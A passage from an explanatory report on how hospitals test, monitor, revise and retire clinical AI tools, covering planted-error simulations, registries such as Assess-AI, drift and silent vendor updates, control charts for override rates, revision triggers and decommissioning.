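The next test is therefore a simulation with planted errors, in which staff use the real screen and the draft protocol on invented patients. Besides measuring what share of the errors staff catch, the team should stage the situations the protocol was written for, such as a morning when 110 drafts are waiting, no qualified nurse is on shift, and the shift lead has never switched the tool off. If three of five shift leads can't find the switch, the protocol should include a picture of it. If nearly every nurse misses the same planted error, the screen is probably the cause, and another training session won't help. Observers should also note where staff depart from the protocol and still do well, because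 their way may make a better rule.

The last test is a limited launch with real patients in one or two teams. A person checks every output, and the launch stops on a set date unless somebody decides to continue. Hospitals tend to start with the team that is keenest on the tool, which makes the results look better than they will be elsewhere, so an ordinary team is a fairer choice. If the other teams then start in random order, those still waiting can serve as a comparison group with almost no extra effort.

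The stop rules should set numerical limits. The clinic might suspend the launch if one reply causes serious harm, or if more than 10% of replies miss the one-day deadline two days running. A limited launch can show that the protocol is workable, but it is too small to justify less supervision. Even after 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about one in 80.

### When a small hospital can't afford the tests

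All this takes money and people that many hospitals don't have. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of companies and health systems, issued recommendations on using AI in care. The two groups asked each hospital to validate and test its AI tools and to keep monitoring them, more often where the risk is higher. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, and his colleagues replied in *JAMA* that this was a good start but would be a heavy burden for small hospital systems.

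Cohen explains the objection in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*. People at major hospital systems have told him that properly vetting one complex algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most American hospitals are small community hospitals, and many couldn't pay that once, let alone for every tool. When he spoke, hospitals didn't yet have to follow the recommendations to be accredited, but he saw signs of a move towards requiring it. Hospitals would have to take such a requirement seriously, because accreditation affects whether they can bill Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

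The figure is second-hand and comes from large institutions, which may test more than a small hospital needs to. But the objection would still hold if testing cost a third as much. Hospitals also cannot rely on one national test alone, as they largely do for drugs. Cohen notes that researchers can mostly describe in advance how the effects of aspirin or a statin will vary between patients, whereas the results of an AI tool depend on staffing and on its users' training and experience.

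FUTURE-AI's experts thought it was impractical to require independent evaluation of everything. Cohen thinks a full evaluation by every hospital is impractical, and also wasteful because hospitals repeat the same work and don't share what they learn. The obvious compromise is to divide the testing into a part that is the same everywhere and a part that varies from place to place.

| Hospitals can share | Each hospital has to do |
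|---|---|
| Accuracy on a common set of cases, with results for subgroups | A small check on its own patients and equipment |
| A list of the tool's known errors | A check that its own data reach the tool complete and on time |
| A bank of planted errors and simulated cases | A measurement of its own staff's catch rate |
| Model protocol clauses and contract terms | A drill with the people actually on shift |

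Suppose the full evaluation costs $400,000, of which $300,000 is for work the hospitals can share. If 20 hospitals take part, each pays $15,000 for the shared work and $100,000 for its own local work. With 100 hospitals, each pays $3,000 plus the same $100,000. The split is an assumption, but under any split, adding partners beyond the first couple of dozen saves very little, and each hospital's cost then depends mainly on how cheaply it can do the local part. A ready-made bank of simulated cases would help most, because writing convincing errors takes expert time. The partners would have to keep the bank away from vendors, who could otherwise tune their products to pass.

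Someone also has to do the testing that hospitals have in common. The Biden administration favoured "assurance labs", private organisations that would work with the government and test algorithms against agreed standards. According to Cohen, the Trump administration accepts that there is a problem but has signalled that it dislikes this solution, and it had not fully set out its own. Labs would resolve much of the practical objection that FUTURE-AI's experts raised, since one evaluation could serve hundreds of hospitals. They would need income from somewhere other than the vendors whose products they judge.

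Registries are further along. The American College of Radiology runs one called Assess-AI, which collects de-identified results from practices and lets each compare its figures with national benchmarks for the same use, including detecting collapsed lungs. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day sees fewer than 90 collapsed lungs a year, so it has far too few cases to notice a modest fall in sensitivity on its own. Pooled data can show that a product performs poorly everywhere, and before buying it, a hospital can ask to see how it performs at sites of a similar size.

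The registry measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report, using a language model to extract the finding from that report. If the radiologist saw the AI's flag before writing, the report is not independent of the AI. A department whose radiologists accept every flag would show excellent agreement. High agreement is therefore only mildly reassuring, though low agreement is a good reason to investigate. The registry's data also come from tools already in use, so early adopters have to test without that data.

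Some hospitals won't manage even the local part of the testing. They can wait for others' results, or keep to uses in which an error is easy to notice and reverse. Waiting has a drawback, as Cohen stresses, because AI might do the most good in places that lack specialists, and hospitals there are the least able to test it. A town with no eye specialist has more to gain from automated retinal screening than a city with twenty. A government or foundation that can fund only a few local evaluations would do better to fund them in towns like that.

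## Monitoring practice and revising the guidance

Tests before launch show how a protocol works with the software, staff and patients a hospital has at the time. These change later as the vendor updates the model, experienced nurses leave, or a bad flu season alters the messages patients send. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring how well the protocol works, and it should decide in advance which results will make it revise the protocol or switch the AI off.

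### What to measure each month

For the invented clinic whose AI drafts replies to patients, a monthly report could fit on one page:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What a bad result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors in the AI's drafts | A clinician judges a random sample of the original drafts | The tool is getting worse |
| Override rate | The log of drafts that nurses discarded or changed for medical reasons | The tool or the reviewing has changed |
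| Review time | Time stamps in the log | Nurses are skimming, or the drafts need more work |
| Harm to patients | Incident reports, complaints, emergency visits soon after a reply | Errors are getting past the review |
| Results by patient group | A separate sample for each listed group | A good average hides a badly served group |
| Adherence to the protocol | Late replies, untested reviewers, days when the queue passed its limit | The rule doesn't fit the work |

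Whether staff follow the protocol is easy to leave out of monitoring because it isn't about the AI. But suppose the shift lead is meant to switch the tool off when the queue passes 90 drafts. If the queue passed 90 on six days last month and the lead switched the tool off on only one of them, the clinic has no working fallback.

Tools that raise alerts also need an alert budget, which *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends setting before launch. The budget might specify how many alerts a clinician should expect per shift and what share should lead to action. If alerts double from 10 to 20 a shift and nurses still act on five, that share falls from a half to a quarter. Under the framework, a lasting change like this is a reason to retune the tool, redesign the work around it or consider removing it.

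It also recommends splitting override rates by specialty, ward and seniority. A senior specialist may override most alerts because the tool is poor, while a junior doctor who accepts most of them may need training. Who operates the equipment can matter as much. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. Five patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but a hospital that averaged results across operators would miss any such difference.

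Some warning signs take very little effort to collect. Gaube and colleagues suggest counting IT tickets about the tool and watching for unusually long processing times. They also suggest that senior clinicians and safety teams review these signs on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and after any incident, sudden shift or update.

### Drift and silent updates

Drift is a change in an AI system's performance over time, and it can happen even if nobody changes the software. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two kinds. In dataset drift, the inputs change, such as when a laboratory's new instruments give slightly different values. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes, such as when a new treatment improves the outlook for patients with the same test results. A hospital may be able to correct the laboratory values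 before they reach the model, but if the outlook has changed, someone has to retrain or replace the model.

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected dataset drift by monitoring the inputs to a model that predicts which chronic patients are likely to be hospitalised. Nurses follow up these patients every six months to two years, depending on the prediction. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the monitoring system detected in mid-2023 that values for one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, had shifted. Clalit then reran the model on past data, with and without a correction, to see how much the predictions changed. The test had little influence on the predictions, but the same shift in a more important input could have changed which patients the nurses saw first. Monitoring inputs is faster than checking predictions against outcomes, which would have required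 Clalit to wait and see which patients were admitted.

Sometimes the patient population changes abruptly. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts, and that one hospital temporarily disabled them. It also describes a simulation in which predictive models used in intensive care impaired one another's performance. If doctors act on a kidney-injury alert and prevent the injury, a second model that predicts death is then applied to patients unlike those it was trained on. A hospital that introduces a new model should therefore recheck the existing ones that cover the same patients.

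Vendor updates are another source of change. Researchers working with the AI operations team at the University of California, San Francisco, monitored AI-written consultation notes and the edits clinicians made to them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that such monitoring is necessary because vendors often update their products without notice and reveal little about how an update will change the drafts. *Silent Updates* (2026) cautions anyone relying on published test results that the version in the compliance documents may no longer be the one in use.

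In its practice parameter, the ACR asks manufacturers to notify customers before deploying a new version. A clinic can also check for changes itself, for example by running the same 50 invented messages through the drafting tool every Monday and comparing the replies with last week's. Language models may word the same answer differently each time, so the clinic should compare clinical content, such as whether a reply still mentions a patient's allergy. If the content changes but the messages and settings haven't, the clinic should ask the vendor what it altered. The fixed messages can't show how the tool handles current patients, so the clinic still needs its monthly sample of new drafts.

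### How Assess-AI compares sites

When a hospital's figures worsen, ACR's Assess-AI registry can help it work out whether the cause is the product or something local. The registry shows each site its rate of agreement between the AI and the radiologists' reports beside the national figure. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a site can also compare itself with hospitals similar in, for example, region, trauma level and urban or rural setting. The date of the scan is the only identifying health information it has to submit. If agreement falls at every site after an update, the product is the likely cause, but if it falls at only one, the staff there should look first at their scanners, settings and patients. Sites can also investigate individual disagreements locally, according to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026).

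The language model that extracts the findings from the reports can make mistakes, so ACR calls its answers a "surrogate ground truth". With a rare condition, a few mistakes can badly distort the picture. Take 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 120 show a collapsed lung, and software that flags 113 of those. If the language model wrongly extracts "collapsed lung" from 1% of the other 9,880 reports, it adds about 99 false cases, and the software will have flagged only about four of them. The software's sensitivity then appears to be

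(113 + 4) ÷ (120 + 99) = 53%

although its true sensitivity is 94%. Comparisons between sites may still be fair if the language model makes the same mistakes everywhere. But if ACR changed the language model, every site's figures could move overnight with no change in the imaging software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses this problem for any AI that judges another. Its remedy is to rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled, which exposes a change in the judge, and to have clinicians review fresh cases as well.

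The registry is still small. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, a report from the imaging informatics society's June 2026 meeting, 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled. Those facilities are spread over a dozen uses and presumably several products for each, so a rural hospital may find few others like it. Cost is less of an obstacle than it is for local testing. Listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, plus $500 for hospitals new to ACR's registries.

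### A control chart for overrides

Monthly figures vary by chance, and managers who investigate every rise will soon give up. A control chart separates ordinary variation from changes that probably have a particular cause, which engineers call "special-cause variation". *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal to borrow this method from manufacturing.

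The clinic first works out its usual override rate, p, from a period when the service was running well. For a sample of n cases a month, it draws limits three standard errors above and below that rate:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a usual rate of 8% and 200 cases a month, the standard error is 1.92 percentage points, so the upper limit is 8 + 5.8 = 13.8%. The next table shows what happens if the true rate rises to 12%, which is 1.5 times the usual rate.

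| Cases sampled a month | Lower limit | Upper limit | Chance that a given month's figure exceeds the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2% | 13.8% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 10.6% | 92% |

With 200 cases a month, the clinic would take four or five months on average to notice the rise. With 1,000, it would almost certainly notice within two months. The software logs every override automatically, so the clinic has no reason to sample for this measure. It can chart all of the drafts its nurses read under selective review, about 1,300 a month. Small samples are a problem mainly for measures that need a clinician's judgment, such as the rate of harmful errors.

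A service with few cases can use narrower limits. At two standard errors, the upper limit for 200 cases is 11.8%, and the clinic would have a better than even chance of noticing the rise each month. It would also get a false alarm about every three years, instead of about every thirty at three standard errors. If responding to an alarm takes only an afternoon of reading drafts, the narrower limit is the better choice.

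Another method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds up small excesses from month to month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists it among the techniques that researchers have used to monitor AI. Each month, the clinic could add the override rate's excess over 10% to a running total, or subtract any shortfall without going below zero, and investigate when the total passes 5 percentage points. Rates of 11.5%, 12.5% and 12% would bring the total to 1.5, then 4, then 6 points, so the clinic would investigate in the third month even though every monthly rate was well below 13.8%.

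Whichever method it uses, the clinic should keep its baseline fixed until it has a reason to change it. If staff recalculate the "usual" rate every month from the latest figures, the limits will fall along with a slow decline, and the rate will never cross them.

### When overrides fall

A fall in overrides may mean that the AI has improved. *Learning to Detect Shifts* describes an update in the rheumatology department in San Francisco that made the AI's notes more concise, after which clinicians less often had to restructure them or cut irrelevant text. But fewer edits could also mean that clinicians have stopped reading closely. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a system of confidence scores cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% where the AI was most confident. The paper presents this as better agreement between AI and clinicians, but the figures would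 be the same if the scores had simply persuaded clinicians to defer.

In the invented clinic, the override rate might fall from 8% to 4% in two ways. These figures are for every 1,000 drafts that nurses read, and assume that nurses change only faulty ones:

| | Before | The AI improved | Nurses became less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Corrected by nurses | 80 | 40 | 40 |
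| Sent uncorrected | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Share of faulty drafts corrected | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The override log is identical in the last two columns, yet patients receive six times as many faulty replies in the last one. To find out whether the AI has improved or the nurses have become less careful, the clinic needs an independent re-read. A clinician who doesn't know what the nurses decided judges 300 drafts they left unchanged against the patients' records. She would find about three faulty drafts in the first case and about 19 in the second, so even this modest sample is enough to tell them apart clearly. She should decide what each reply needs to contain before she reads the draft.

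For tasks where clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, the log can help show how the AI affects their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Once the diagnosis is known, the hospital can count how often clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they switched from wrong to right.

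### Five triggers for revision

Monitoring is of little use if nobody has to act on the results. A protocol should list the events that trigger its review and specify, for each one, who decides what to do, how quickly, and whether the AI stays in use for patient care in the meantime. The times below are a starting point for the invented clinic, and a hospital with riskier uses would shorten them.

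| Trigger | Who decides | How fast | Does use stop meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The clinical lead for AI | Before it goes live, or within one working day if the vendor gave no notice | The old version stays in use. If that's impossible, nurses read every draft |
| Changed intended use | The AI governance committee | Before the first patient | The new use waits and the old one continues |
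| New trial evidence | The committee, with a specialist in the field | Within three months, or one week if the trial found serious harm | Only if the harm could apply locally |
| Serious incident | The shift lead stops the tool, and the safety lead investigates | At once, with a first review within one working day | Yes, for the affected use |
| New law | The legal lead and the committee | Before the law takes effect | Only if the use would then be unlawful |

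A hospital can use a procedure from imaging to manage new versions of a model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system in which a model that breaches its monitoring limits returns to a silent trial. If the problem persists, the hospital rolls back to the earlier version. A vendor that hosts the software on its own servers may have deleted that version, so the hospital should ask for a right to it when negotiating the contract.

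Staff can change how they use a tool without anyone deciding that they should. If nurses find the drafting tool helpful, someone will eventually try it on a message about a drug dose, a use the clinic has excluded. A monthly search of the log for drug names would reveal this. The committee can then enforce the exclusion or grade the new use.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. If a vendor issues ten versions in a year and each is slightly worse than the last at detecting urgent symptoms, every version may pass if the clinic compares it only with the one before. At least once a year, the clinic should compare the current version with the one it originally approved.

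### Fixed cycles, audit triggers and living guidelines

Professional bodies revise their guidance at very different speeds. ACR reviews each practice parameter after five years, or sooner if there is reason to. Its parameters take effect on 1 October of the year it approves them, so the one on imaging AI need not be reviewed until 2031. However, the parameter allows practitioners to depart from it because of advances in knowledge or technology since publication.

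Singapore also took five years to update its AI in Healthcare Guidelines, publishing the first version in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the second in 2026. Hospitals that wanted national advice on language models had to rely for several years on a text that predated the models' widespread use. In August, Tan (2026), in *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How*, described the move from AI that recommends to AI that acts, which calls for checks on actions as well as outputs.

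According to Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA's policy of June 2026 calls for a new audit whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially, and at least once a year regardless. The policy covers the tools that health insurers use to decide what they will pay for, and the AMA can only lobby for it, but the same triggers would suit clinical tools equally well. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, also sets a yearly minimum, with more frequent checks where a failure would be more dangerous. A yearly audit of the tool doesn't require anyone to revise the guidance, so it is compatible with ACR's slower cycle.

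In a living guideline, the panel updates a recommendation as soon as the evidence justifies it. The panel chooses the few questions whose answers new studies are likely to change. Staff search the literature at fixed intervals, often monthly, and add relevant studies to the existing analysis. The panel decides in advance what evidence would reopen a recommendation, such as the first trial to measure cancers instead of polyps. When such evidence appears, the panel votes on that recommendation alone and publishes a dated version that lists the changes. The AGA's guideline on polyp-detection software is a living guideline, so its panel can replace "no recommendation" without revising the whole text.

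Frequent literature searches don't guarantee that a document is current. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a living evidence brief from Australia, draws on weekly screening of leading medical journals and includes items from February 2026, but it still describes the European Union as developing its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Updates need to include rereading old passages as well as adding new ones. The brief also states that many of its proposed solutions are theoretical, and updating it more often can't make up for missing studies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) calls for registries along with living reviews, so that there is evidence from routine use to review.

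Revising a protocol too often takes up staff time and can be more dangerous than leaving it slightly out of date. If 200 people in a hospital follow a protocol and each needs an hour to learn a new version, monthly revisions take 2,400 hours a year and quarterly ones take 800. With monthly revisions, a nurse who works one shift a week would meet a new version about every fourth shift, and some nurses would keep following the old one from memory.

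The hospital can reduce this conflict by keeping details that change quickly in a one-page annex, separate from the main text. The main text would state who reviews a draft, what the reviewer may change and when staff must switch the tool off. The annex would list the approved version, the cut-off and the known errors, and the clinical lead could change it in a day. The hospital would collect ordinary improvements to the main text for a quarterly release, and issue a change at once only when waiting could harm a patient. For national guidelines, a living approach makes sense where new trial results are arriving and could change what hospitals do. A principle such as recording the software version can safely go five years between reviews.

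### Suspending or retiring a system

The person on duty has to be able to stop the AI when something goes wrong. Dennstädt and colleagues say that overseers need the technical means to deactivate it. For example, a night nurse doesn't have those means if she must wait for the IT department to open in the morning.

When the AI is stopped, staff need a visible notice that it is off, and they switch to the fallback in the protocol. Someone also has to deal with the outputs it produced before anyone noticed the fault, starting with those that could still do harm. The committee should restart the AI only when it knows the cause, the AI has passed the fixed test cases again, and reviewers are available to check every output for the first few weeks.

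A hospital may retire a system because it no longer performs well, a better one exists, or the vendor has stopped supporting it. The ACR gives this decision to the same governance group that approves new models. NHS guidance advises agreeing the arrangements for retiring a system at procurement, when the buyer can still ask the developer for the necessary information. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of keeping an old system against the risk of removing it and moving its data. The Australian Government's *Decommission* guidance covers the whole system around the model, because a forgotten connection to patient records can lead to a data breach. The hospital should close connections to patient records but keep the logs.

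Patients can also depend on a retired system without knowing it. If a service like Clalit's withdrew its risk model, some patients would still be waiting up to two years to see a nurse because the model had rated them low-risk. Before switching the model off, the service would need to identify everyone whose next appointment was scheduled using a prediction, have a clinician or a replacement tool reassess them, and offer earlier appointments to those who need them.
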